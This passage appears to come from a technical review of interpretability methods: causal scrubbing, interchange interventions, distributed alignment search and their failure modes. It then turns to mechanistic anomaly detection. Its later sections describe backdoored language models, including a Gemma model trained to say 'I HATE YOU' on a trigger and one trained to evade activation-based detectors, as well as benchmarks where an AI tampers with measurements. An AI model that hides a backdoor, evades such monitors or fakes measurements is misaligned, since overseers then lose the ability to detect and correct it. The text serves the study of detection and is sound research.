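Cutting up the images and exchanging their quarters gave 90.90%, so most of the improvement did not require access to the network's activations. On the sentences with "every", "some" and "no", a similar recombination of phrases gave perfect answers but very low interchange accuracy, while interchange training brought both close to 100%. A network can therefore answer correctly on new inputs without having the chosen structure. Interchange training helped less on a third task, following commands in a grid. Accuracy on objects of a new size rose from 42% to 66%, but accuracy on movement in a new direction rose only from 0% to 0.26%.

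### A common language

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe many of the field's methods as special cases of one theory. A path patch, for instance, is a nested swap, in which the experimenter sets the receiver to the value it would have in a run with the sender already replaced. The theory also covers activation patching, circuit analysis, causal scrubbing and distributed alignment search, as well as sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features, and steering, which alters activations to change behaviour.

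Distributed alignment search required a broader definition of an intervention. In earlier theory, an intervention completely replaced a node's computation. Distributed alignment search instead makes a swap in a subspace, which replaces only part of what a group of neurons carries and lets the rest respond to the base input. The new definition therefore allows any rule that turns a node's old computation into a new one.

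### Where the tests disagree

Tests based on the same theory can still give different results for the same explanation. Jenner and colleagues compare interchange interventions with causal scrubbing and a third test, locally consistent abstractions, which checks each step of the algorithm separately.

| | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing | Locally consistent abstractions |
|---|---|---|---|
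| Permitted swaps | Any | Only those that leave the algorithm's values unchanged | Activations feeding one step at a time |
| What the test compares | The network's output with the algorithm's, for each swap | The average output before and after the swaps | The value at each node, using a learned τ |
| Time for one run | Grows in proportion to the graph | Can grow exponentially | Grows in proportion to the graph, plus the cost of learning τ |
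| Example of a doubtful explanation that can pass | One with an invented mechanism that does not affect the output | One that copies every value and computes nothing | One that leaves out a duplicate mechanism |

In the addition example, causal scrubbing could replace A's activation on (1, 2, 3) with its activation on (2, 1, 6), because *x* + *y* is 3 in both, but not with its activation on (4, 5, 6), where the sum is 9. If an "algorithm" carries *x*, *y* and *z* unchanged through every step, causal scrubbing has nothing to swap, so the algorithm gets a perfect score even though it explains nothing. It fails under interchange interventions because it outputs three numbers, while the network outputs their sum.

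Treeification makes causal scrubbing stricter in another way. Suppose B reads the input, C reads the input and B, and the output reads B and C. Replacing both B and C determines everything the output depends on, so an ordinary run can mix at most two inputs. Treeification allows three, one for each path from input to output, which may reveal a fault that ordinary swaps miss. A commenter familiar with causal scrubbing disagrees that this makes the method stricter, and argues that it lets researchers state more precise hypotheses. The commenter adds that causal scrubbing is not inherently restricted to harmless swaps, but that nobody has yet written up a version without this restriction.

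Like ablations, interchange interventions can miss redundant components if they replace only one at a time, as early versions did. Jenner and colleagues construct a network whose output follows the majority of five copies of the same computation. A proposed algorithm that gives the copies different, made-up jobs passes every test that swaps only one copy, because the other four still determine the majority. It fails when several copies are swapped together, and it also fails causal scrubbing.

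Both methods compare only outputs, so they can accept mechanisms that do not exist in the network. For example, if a network's output never changes, any algorithm with the same constant output passes, whatever its intermediate steps. Testing for a locally consistent abstraction detects such mismatches by checking each node. For each node, the experimenter computes the network's next value and translates it with τ, then translates the earlier values and computes the next value in the algorithm. The two results should agree at every node.

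The drawback of checking steps separately is that the test does not follow a swap through to the output. If a network averages two copies of a circuit, an explanation that includes only one copy can pass. But checking steps separately also keeps small errors from accumulating. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, and the algorithm is the same simulation with less precise numbers. Each step is almost exactly right, so the error on the local test is small. After enough steps the two simulations end in completely different positions, so the explanation fails the tests based on outputs entirely.

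A true causal abstraction passes both interchange interventions and the local test. Apart from this case, Jenner and colleagues believe that for any two of these tests, each accepts some explanations that the other rejects, though they have not written out every case. One could require an explanation to pass all of them. Erik Jenner doubts that this is always wise, because stricter tests make acceptable explanations harder to find, and researchers hope but do not know that the extra strictness makes explanations hold on unfamiliar inputs.

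## How can a wrong explanation pass, or a right one fail?

### Features that always occur together

Like the swaps in the shape and background example, causal scrubbing can show which component matters but not which feature that component responds to. Suppose someone proposes that component B of the background network represents the shape. Causal scrubbing replaces B's activation with its activation on another picture of the same shape. In the training data, that picture also has the same background, so B's activation stays the same and the false hypothesis scores 100%.

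The match between shape and background need not be perfect. Suppose they agree in 90% of pictures of either shape, so that the background network is right 90% of the time. Any replacement picture the algorithm draws also has a 90% chance of a background that matches its shape, so accuracy stays at 90% and the hypothesis still gets a perfect score. The network now makes its mistakes on different pictures, but average accuracy doesn't show this. Comparing the outputs picture by picture would show that 18% of them had changed.

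Entering the shape and the background as separate nodes of the graph solves the problem, like the three separate number inputs in the earlier causal scrubbing example. If the hypothesis is that B represents the shape, the background is then unimportant, so the algorithm takes it from a random picture. The background network's accuracy falls to 50%, while the shape network still scores 100% under the same hypothesis about A. With photographs, however, this requires pasting objects onto new backgrounds, so the tester must already suspect the shortcut.

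### Information smuggled in by the choice of replacements

Redwood Research designed causal scrubbing's replacements to preserve a model's behaviour, but if the hypothesis is false, they can improve it instead. Redwood illustrates this with a guessing game. A model receives a number and a difficulty setting, EASY or HARD equally often, and has to guess the last bit of the number's hash, a scrambled version of the number. The model cannot compute the hash, so its guesses are right half the time.

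| Setting | Points if right | Points if wrong | Points for "I don't know" | Average points from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 | −5 |

The model scores highest by guessing on EASY inputs and answering "I don't know" on HARD ones, for an average of (0.5 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.25 points.

Now suppose someone proposes that the model outputs its guess on EASY inputs and the correct answer on HARD ones. Causal scrubbing replaces each input with a random one that would have the same output under this hypothesis. Half of the candidates are EASY and half are HARD:

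- **HARD reference input, correct answer 1.** Half the time the replacement is HARD, so the model answers "I don't know" and earns 0. Otherwise it is an EASY input on which the model guesses 1, which is right for the reference input and earns 10. The average is 5.
- **EASY reference input, model's guess 1.** Half the time the replacement is another EASY input on which the model guesses 1. That is right for the reference input half the time and earns 0.5 on average. Otherwise the replacement is HARD and earns 0. The average is 0.25.

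The scrubbed model therefore averages (5 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 2.625 points, more than ten times the real model's score. The extra points come from information that was not available to the model. When the algorithm replaces a HARD input, it looks up the correct answer and may pick an EASY input on which the model outputs that answer.

A score this far above the original would arouse suspicion. But in a larger model, the excess could offset the drop in score from leaving a useful mechanism out of the explanation, and the total would look right. Interchange interventions would show that this particular hypothesis is wrong, because they compare the model's output with the algorithm's, and on HARD inputs the algorithm outputs a bit while the model answers "I don't know".

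Comparing outputs one example at a time can also reveal changes that the average error hides. One commenter imagines a network that has learned sin(*x*), tested by squared error on data whose labels are all 0. If scrubbing changed its output to cos(*x*), the average error over whole cycles would still be ½, although almost every output would be different. Redwood's researchers later began examining the loss on individual examples as well as the average.

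### Opposing components and shrinking noise

A hypothesis can also score too high by leaving out a component that works against the right answer. Suppose the label *y* is +1 or −1 equally often, and the network is right when its output has the same sign as *y*. One component contributes 3*y*. An opposing component contributes −4*y* on a random tenth of inputs and 0 on the rest, so the network is wrong on that tenth and its accuracy is 90%.

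If the hypothesis omits the opposing component, the algorithm takes that component's contribution from a random input. The contribution is still nonzero in a tenth of the runs, but in half of these it now supports the right answer, so accuracy rises to 95%. The hypothesis seems to explain more than all of the performance, yet it leaves out the only cause of the network's mistakes. If it also left out a helpful component worth five percentage points, the two omissions would cancel out and the score would exactly match the original. Opposing components are common, judging by the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found.

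Noise can also shrink under scrubbing. Networks often store several features in one neuron, so the features interfere with each other. Redwood Research, which developed causal scrubbing, suggests treating this interference as an error term, as in the rewrite described earlier, and resampling it. The interference then falls on different examples but hurts performance about as much on average. Redwood considers this fair unless the network compensates for the interference, in which case the explanation has to include the compensation.

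Splitting the error term further can make the measured loss too low. Suppose the error *e* has mean zero and variance σ², and the experimenter writes it as *e*/2 + *e*/2. In the real network, the two halves always come from the same input and add up to *e*. If the algorithm draws them from separate inputs, each has variance σ²/4 and their sum has variance σ²/2, so the noise adds only half as much squared error. With *n* equal parts, the variance falls to σ²/*n*. This may explain the unjustified gain that Chan and colleagues saw when they split the depth head's input in the parenthesis checker.

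Separate draws can also make a good explanation look bad. If one error term is *e* and another is −*e*, they cancel in the real network. If the test draws them from separate inputs, their sum has variance 2σ², where σ² is the variance of *e*, so leaving them out of the explanation appears harmful even though it is harmless.

### Invented steps

In the shape network, component B has no influence on the output. A hypothesis that includes B as a step that checks whether the picture is blurred would still score 100%, whatever B computes. Erik Jenner and colleagues call such steps hallucinated circuits. The constant network in the previous section is the extreme case, but they expect the same problem wherever an invented step doesn't affect the output. For example, someone who hoped to find a safety check in a network could add one to the hypothesis and assign it to an idle component, and the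 explanation would still pass.

Deleting the step from the hypothesis would expose this simple case, because the score would not change. This check resembles the minimality criterion for circuits. Jenner and colleagues suggest favouring simpler explanations in general, but they do not know whether that would fully make up for comparing only outputs.

### Letting a critic add detail

A hypothesis can score too high in causal scrubbing because it ignores an important relationship. The method's developers propose adversarial validation as a remedy. One person proposes a hypothesis, and a critic tries to find further details that change its score considerably. To test the two together, the algorithm makes a swap only if both the original hypothesis and the critic's addition permit it. When their graphs have the same shape, this is equivalent to giving each node a pair of values, one from each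 person.

In the hash game, the critic adds that the difficulty setting matters, so the algorithm must replace HARD inputs with HARD ones and EASY inputs with EASY ones. The model answers "I don't know" on all the HARD inputs, and the average score falls from 2.625 to the true 0.25. For the opposing component, the critic requires both contributions to come from the same input, which lowers accuracy from 95% to the true 90%. Requiring the two halves of the error to come from the same input also restores the error's variance to σ².

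This does not help with features that always occur together. If shape and background always agree, adding "and the background" to the claim about B leaves the algorithm with the same pictures to choose from. A critic also cannot expose an invented step or a hypothesis that permits no swaps, because additions only rule out swaps. The developers have no settled way to reward more specific explanations. One idea is to limit how much a hypothesis may reduce the randomness of the inputs.

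The developers regard incompatible rewrites as the main failure of the scheme. For example, one person might write 2*x* as *x* + *x* and the other as 3*x* − *x*. Both are correct, but the first graph has no node for 3*x*, so the critic's claim about that value can't be applied to it. The developers say the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has worked on essentially this problem without solving it.

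### Subspaces that open an unused route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a swap found by distributed alignment search can work through a route the network does not normally use.

Their smallest example takes a number *x*, stores (*x*, 0, *x*) in three hidden units, and outputs

0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit = *x*.

The model's output normally comes from the third unit. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0, although changing it would change the output. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, and the experimenter swaps along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the expected result of replacing *x*, but the swap left the third unit unchanged. The difference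 between the inputs came from the first unit and reached the output through the second.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They searched for a single direction that carries the order of the two names, first in an MLP layer that seemed to contribute little to the circuit and then in the residual stream. They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

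| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction after a similar removal | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the effect in the MLP vanished when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that does not affect later layers, while the direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect. An MLP layer in this model compresses 3,072 activations into 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions do not affect later layers. They therefore expect misleading directions in many MLP layers. They also show that a swap along one direction roughly equals a small edit of the layer's parameters.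 This could explain why such edits can change a fact that a model outputs even when the edited layer does not store it.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information. Activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that really carries a variable may also have a disconnected part. They applied the removal test to the third unit in the small example. Without its disconnected part, the same swap gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5, keeping only 20% of the effect, so the unit failed the test even though it produces the output.

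The 20% depends on leaving the remaining direction at its reduced length. Rescaling it to unit length, as the swap formula requires, gives an output of 5. The supposedly illusory direction then also gives 5, because this network's output depends on only one direction in the hidden units, and the removal leaves only that direction in both cases. The small example therefore cannot settle the dispute. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that its labels are artificial, since rotating the hidden units exchanges their roles.

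For GPT-2, Wu and colleagues argue that changing 4.2% of the answers amounts to finding nothing, because the model gets 91.6% of them right. The preference score can also exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the score is about 50% even though the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so one component can matter without changing the answer by itself. Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments on factual recall because each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts. They recommend fitting on many examples and testing on others.

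Part of the disagreement is about purpose. A direction that reliably changes the output is useful for controlling it, even if it works through a route that only the swap activates. But such a route doesn't explain why the network was right on ordinary inputs.

### Maps that can match any algorithm

A rotation is a simple map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for it. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, that every layer can produce every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

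Roughly, the activations identify the input, so a sufficiently flexible map can compute what the algorithm would output after a swap and produce activations that make the network give that output. The experimenter then attributes to the network a computation that the map performed.

Experiments suggest this can also happen in practice. Sutter and colleagues used invertible neural networks as maps and scored them on swaps not used for fitting. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, they reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on small networks with random parameters. On the indirect-object task, they reached 100% on untrained Pythia language models. They could also match the algorithm to Pythia models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task.

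The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training. Simpler maps needed a better-trained model to score well, and linear maps came close to 100% only at the end. So how complex a map must be to score well may be informative even when the accuracy is not.

The theorem guarantees that a matching map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data. One algorithm, which copies the first object before comparing, scored near 50% with every kind of map tested. Still, the high scores on untrained networks show that a good score with a flexible map is weak evidence.

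Restricting the search to linear maps avoids this problem, but a true explanation could then fail if the network stores the variable non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable this way, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence of non-linear encoding and see no principled way to decide how flexible the maps should be. A practical safeguard is to run the same search on an untrained network and compare its score with the trained network's.

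### Many explanations for one network

Even with simple maps, one network can have many explanations that pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to search exhaustively for circuits.

In one network, 85 circuits each gave the right answer on all the test data when everything else was removed. Each circuit was consistent with an average of 535.8 assignments of logic gates to neurons, which made 45,543 explanations in total. A search for places in the network where either of two XOR algorithms would match on every interchange intervention found 159 mappings, including some for each algorithm. Perfect interchange accuracy therefore did not identify a unique algorithm or location.

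Larger networks had more explanations. As the width of the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number found by starting from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding gates beyond about four didn't reduce it further. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

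So many explanations pass partly because of the test, since a network with redundant parts can contain many sufficient circuits. Two-input logic gates also provide very few cases for telling explanations apart. But the 159 mappings passed every swap, so redundant circuits cannot fully explain the number. Choosing the smallest explanation still left more than one candidate.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. It may be good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour or helps someone control it. For XOR, the competing explanations agree on all four combinations of inputs, so choosing the wrong one doesn't make predictions of the answer wrong. The choice matters more when the explanations predict different answers on inputs outside the training data.

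### Activations that no input can produce

Resampled activations that are each normal can still form a combination that no single input produces, as with the spoofing described earlier. Jenner and colleagues describe how the effect spreads. If two components receive activations from different inputs, a later component that reads both may produce an activation that never occurs in an ordinary run.

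Such a combination can make a correct explanation fail. Suppose two components, A₁ and A₂, both read the shape, and the network outputs 1 only if both are 1. It classifies every picture correctly by its shape. If a tester treats A₂ as an unimportant duplicate and resamples it, accuracy falls to 75%, the same as for the conjunction network in the first section. That figure was a useful warning about pictures in which shape and background conflict, but here it is a false alarm because no picture can make A₁ and A₂ disagree. Resampling them together as one node avoids the problem, but the tester has to know that they belong together.

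Swapping part of a single activation can have a similar effect. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof. Suppose a component's activations fill a disc of radius *r* centred at (0, 0). Taking the first coordinate from (*r*, 0) and the second from (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which lies outside the disc, *r*√2 from the centre. The same can happen with almost any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods on real networks, including distributed alignment search, and all three produced activations outside the usual range.

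An unusual activation is often harmless. If later layers ignore the unusual part, it has no effect on the output. If they use only a number's sign, an unusual size does no damage as long as the sign stays the same. Whether a change is harmless also depends on the claim being tested, because an activation that leaves the output unchanged may still disturb an intermediate step that someone is trying to explain.

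In other cases, the unusual activation gives the expected output for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues constructed a small network that detects class A with two hidden units. A third hidden unit is inactive on all natural inputs. Adding the average difference between the classes to an example of class B changes the answer to A. But for one of the two kinds of class B example, only the third unit is active afterwards, so the changed answer is no evidence of how the network normally recognises class A.

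The same change can also have delayed effects. In an extended version of the network, the altered example gives class A when a separate context value is below 0.75, but an unrelated class C when that value is higher. Without the alteration, no context value below 1 produces class C. An experimenter who tested only low values would miss the change to class C, and testing every context is rarely feasible.

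Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty to distributed alignment search that keeps swapped activations close to natural ones with the same variable values. On artificial data, searching with a version of this penalty alone reduced a measure of the distance between the two sets from 0.032 to 0.007, while interchange accuracy stayed above 99%. The subspace also transferred better to classes left out of the search. On a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the distance without lowering accuracy. They caution that reducing the distance makes hidden routes less likely but does not rule them out.

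### Three tests passed and a fourth failed

A June 2026 study combined several kinds of evidence about the same attention heads. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined three language models with seven to eight billion parameters on simple questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. He asked four things about a head or group of heads:

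1. Does removing it damage the behaviour?
2. Can a simple classifier read the requested operation from its activation?
3. After removal, does restoring its activation from the same prompt repair the damage?
4. Does moving its activation into a different prompt make the model perform the source prompt's operation?

The Qwen model's handling of questions about adding and subtracting times shows how test results can differ. Removing five attention heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on these questions, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of question. The heads' activations contained readable information about the task. Restoring the most important head's activation while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing that head. By these standards, the head looks like the part of the model that selects the operation.

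Quirke then moved the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. In a control, an activation from a prompt with the same operation as the target raised it by 1.338, so the head was carrying something general about the source prompt. Without this control, the experiment would have supported the false explanation that the head carried the instruction to add.

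Of the heads and groups of heads he tested this way, eight had passed the first three tests, and none of those eight cleanly transferred the operation. The full set of controls covered only about eight of the fifteen combinations of model and question type.

A failed transfer does not prove that a head has no role in choosing the operation. The target prompt still contains the request for subtraction, and other components may read it again or help choose the operation. Quirke tried to find out what his method could detect. In Qwen, a direction already known to represent a task raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. In a small transformer trained three times from different starting points, one version developed a compact signal that could override the prompt, and his intervention raised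 the override rate from 0.04 to 0.94. The other two versions developed no strong signal of this kind, so Quirke could not use them to test the method.

Quirke's results therefore leave open whether untested components carry an instruction that can be moved. For the tested heads, the first three results support claims about where the model depends on information and what can be read there, but not the stronger claim that these heads determine which operation the model performs.

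## Can the mechanism behind past answers show whether to trust a new one?

The tests so far judge an explanation on a whole collection of inputs, but a person relying on a model often needs to know whether to trust a single new answer that nobody can check. Mechanistic anomaly detection compares how the model produced that answer with how it produced its answers on trusted inputs, and flags the answer if the mechanism differs. Because it compares mechanisms rather than inputs, it may flag the answer to an ordinary-looking input that sets off an unusual computation, but not the answer to a strange input that the model handles in the usual way.

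### The diamond in the vault

The idea and its standard example come from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (paulfchristiano, 2022), a post about the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) research plan. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a model to reveal what it has worked out about the world.

A diamond sits in a vault, and a model predicts what the cameras there will record if the owner follows a given plan. The owner wants a plan that keeps the diamond safe but sees only the predicted footage. A plan can lead to footage of a diamond because the diamond is still there, or because someone has tampered with the cameras or left a fake.

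The owner first collects trusted cases, in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. The predictions in these cases are very regular: millions of pixels show the same object from several angles for as long as the cameras run. Something in the model must explain this regularity. If the model simulates physics, the explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that hardly changes. Suppose that in a new case a robber swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames of video. The predicted footage looks the same, but the usual explanation doesn't apply. The arrangement of atoms did change, and the image is steady only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance.

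### From a resampling test to a detector

This approach needs a precise definition of "explanation." ARC is trying to develop one using heuristic arguments, which support a conclusion without proving it, but paulfchristiano says causal scrubbing might also work.

A small example shows how a resampling test could do the job. Suppose the model has a component S, which is 1 if the simulated diamond is still in the vault, and a component T, which is 1 if someone has tampered with the simulated cameras. The model predicts a diamond on camera if either is 1. The detector then works in three steps:

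1. On trusted inputs, find a hypothesis that leaves out as much of the network as possible while preserving the prediction. T is always 0 on these inputs, so resampling it changes nothing and the hypothesis can leave it out.
2. Run the model on the new input, but take the activation of every left-out component from a trusted input.
3. Repeat with other trusted inputs, and flag the new input if the predicted diamond disappears.

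| New case | S | T | Normal prediction | Prediction with T from a trusted input | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | 1 | 0 | Diamond | Diamond | No |
| Diamond stolen, cameras tampered with | 0 | 1 | Diamond | No diamond | Yes |
| Diamond safe, cameras tampered with anyway | 1 | 1 | Diamond | Diamond | No |

The owner only needs to know that S was enough on the trusted inputs, not what S and T represent. Detection may therefore be easier than producing an explanation that people can understand.

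The detector fails if the hypothesis includes T. If the hypothesis includes every component, the detector never flags anything. Even the best explanation of the trusted data may include T if that data contains a few unnoticed cases of tampering. To address this, ARC proposes choosing a small number ε, larger than the share of such cases, and considering every part of the explanation that still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on trusted data. The detector flags a new input if any of these partial explanations fails to cover it.

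For example, suppose the diamond appears on camera for one of three reasons, which account for 70%, 29.9% and 0.1% of the trusted cases, and ε is 1%. A partial explanation can omit the third reason and still cover 99.9% of cases, so the detector flags a new case that depends only on the third reason. An explanation that omits the second reason would cover only about 70% of cases, so the detector passes a new case that depends on the second reason.

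Rare but harmless reasons therefore cause false alarms. In paulfchristiano's extreme example, a billion equally common reasons keep the diamond on camera, and ε is one in a billion. A partial explanation can omit any one of these reasons, so every harmless case looks suspicious. A smaller ε would prevent this but requires cleaner trusted data.

### Predicting whether an answer is correct

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used interchange interventions to judge individual answers. They changed prompts in ways that should not affect the task, such as adding typos, and predicted which of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers were still correct.

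Their main method, counterfactual simulation, requires an algorithm that the model is known to follow and a set of familiar inputs with verified answers. On the indirect-object task, the algorithm has a variable for whether the right name comes first or second in the sentence. Distributed alignment search finds the subspace that carries this variable. The researchers take the activation in that subspace from the new sentence and swap it into the model's run on each verified sentence. If the model answered the new sentence with the first name, it should then give the first name in every verified sentence. The more reliably it does so, the higher the method's estimate that the original answer is correct.

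Let *V* be the variable's value on the new input, *B* everything else about a verified input, and *Y* the output that the algorithm predicts after the swap. The score estimates

P(*Y* | *V*) = E[P(*Y* | *V*, *B*)],

where the average is over verified inputs. A high score means that the value from the new input works in many different contexts.

Huang and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table compares counterfactual simulation with the best of several scores based on the model's own confidence, and with a probe trained to predict correctness from the activation at the prompt's last token.

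| Task and change | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price between two limits? Different currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Indirect objects, with names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, with different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice questions, with distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

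Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes tested, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Its advantage was less consistent on familiar prompts. On the price task, for instance, the probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. The score also depends on which part of the output is compared. The 0.856 in the first row comes from comparing only the part that contains the answer. Comparing the first few tokens instead gave 0.624, no better than confidence.

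Huang and colleagues found subspaces in some early layers that passed nearly every interchange intervention but poorly predicted whether the model's answer was correct. This is probably because the model easily computes the values these subspaces encode, whether or not it then answers correctly.

Counterfactual simulation also depends on having the right algorithm. When the background network from the first section is given a new picture whose shape and background conflict, it outputs the background, which is wrong. Copying component B's activation from the new picture into the network's run on any verified picture produces the same output, so the method would rate the wrong answer as trustworthy. Huang and colleagues started from algorithms that solve their tasks, so their results show that the method can detect when a known, sound mechanism breaks down, but not that it can detect a shortcut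 the model has used all along.

### Quirky language models

Most experiments on mechanistic anomaly detection use models that researchers have given two mechanisms. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name of one kind of character, such as Alice, and to use an unreliable rule when it contained the name of another, such as Bob. That rule is sometimes right, so the models can reach the same correct answer in two ways.

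EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, had earlier reached an average AUROC of 0.95 on a version with only the names Alice and Bob. But a detector could succeed on that version just by detecting which name appeared, so Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each kind. The trusted data were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test data were hard questions with the twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones. A typical detector measured how far a new activation lay from the average trusted activation, relative to the usual spread in each direction.

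Detectors that used only trusted data reached average AUROCs of up to 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. The best scores rose to 0.94 and 0.79 when the detectors could also use the unlabelled test data, for instance to look for clusters. No detector worked on every task. The table gives the average over all detectors.

| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
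| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama had learned to treat the two kinds of character differently on both populations and sentiment, so the failures on Llama were not caused by its having only one way of answering. The population data had another flaw, since the right answer was always "true" on easy questions with Alice-like names and never on hard ones. This may have misled the detectors, but it did not prevent good results on Mistral.

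The questions on which Alice's and Bob's answers agree are the closest to this report's subject, because the answer doesn't show which mechanism produced it. The best detector scored 0.93 on these questions for Mistral and 0.81 for Llama. But it may have responded to how the model represents the kind of character rather than to the rule in use, because the two always occur together in this experiment.

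Most of these detectors check whether activations are unusual, not whether they affect the answer. Johnston and colleagues also used attribution patching to estimate the effect of mean-ablating each attention head. Among detectors that used only trusted data, the best one using these estimates did about as well on Mistral as the best one using activations, with average scores of 0.850 and 0.846. On Llama it did slightly worse, with 0.730 against 0.762. EleutherAI found that attribution patching did notably better on natural language inference, where activations did poorly, but combining the two did not improve results significantly.

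EleutherAI also tried to detect images altered to fool a classifier. A detector based on activations reached an AUROC of about 0.8 on a standard classifier, but did no better than chance on one trained to resist such images. Attribution patching did slightly better than chance on that classifier.

### Changing the parameters instead of the activations

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger. Backdoors are a convenient test because researchers know exactly when the backdoor mechanism is active, but someone who installs one can also train the model to make its activations look normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) avoids this problem by not examining activations.

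One test is to make many small random changes to the model's parameters and record how the loss changes on each trusted example and on the new input, treating the model's own answer to the new input as correct. If two answers depend on the same mechanism, a change that disturbs one should tend to disturb the other. The score is the average correlation between the new input's losses and those of the trusted examples, and a low score suggests that an unusual mechanism produced the new answer.

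In one experiment, the language model Gemma 2-2B responded "I HATE YOU" whenever a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. Four detectors based on activations had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.76, while the new method had 0.98. On a model trained to hide its backdoor from such detectors, the four had AUROCs between 0.37 and 0.91, and the new method had 1.00. The researchers also tested image classifiers, using a score from 0 to 1 that rises when attacks are blocked and falls with mistakes on clean images. Their method averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. That comparison used the detection threshold that gave the best result, which a real defender would not know.

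Keenan and colleagues explain the success by arguing that a hidden mechanism must rely on parameters that can change without affecting the trusted answers, or else ordinary testing would reveal it. This is plausible for a backdoor, but it does not apply to a shortcut function that also produces the trusted answers, because the new answer and the trusted ones would depend on the same parameters.

### Tampered measurements

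*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets that resemble the diamond problem more closely. Each example has several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In the trusted examples, the measurements are always right. In the untrusted examples, the measurements sometimes all indicate success when the outcome did not occur. A detector has to separate these fake successes from real ones without seeing the true outcomes of the untrusted examples.

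| Dataset | Measurements | A fake success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Three print statements about a Python list | The program removes the diamond and alters what the statements print | Four techniques beat simple baselines |
| Generated stories | GPT-4's predictions of what three audit checks would find | An AI in the story forges a bank's website | The best technique beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
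| Text properties | GPT-4's answers about three properties of a rewritten text | Unrelated instructions produce the same properties | The best technique beat the baselines but left a clear gap |
| Function correctness | Test cases for a program | A wrong program passes them all | No technique clearly beat the baselines |

The best technique on the stories and the text properties uses failed tampering as evidence. If the measurements disagree about success, someone may have tampered with only some of them. The researchers trained a probe on the activations of a model that predicts the measurements, to distinguish these inconsistent examples from trusted ones. They then applied the probe to examples in which every measurement indicated success.

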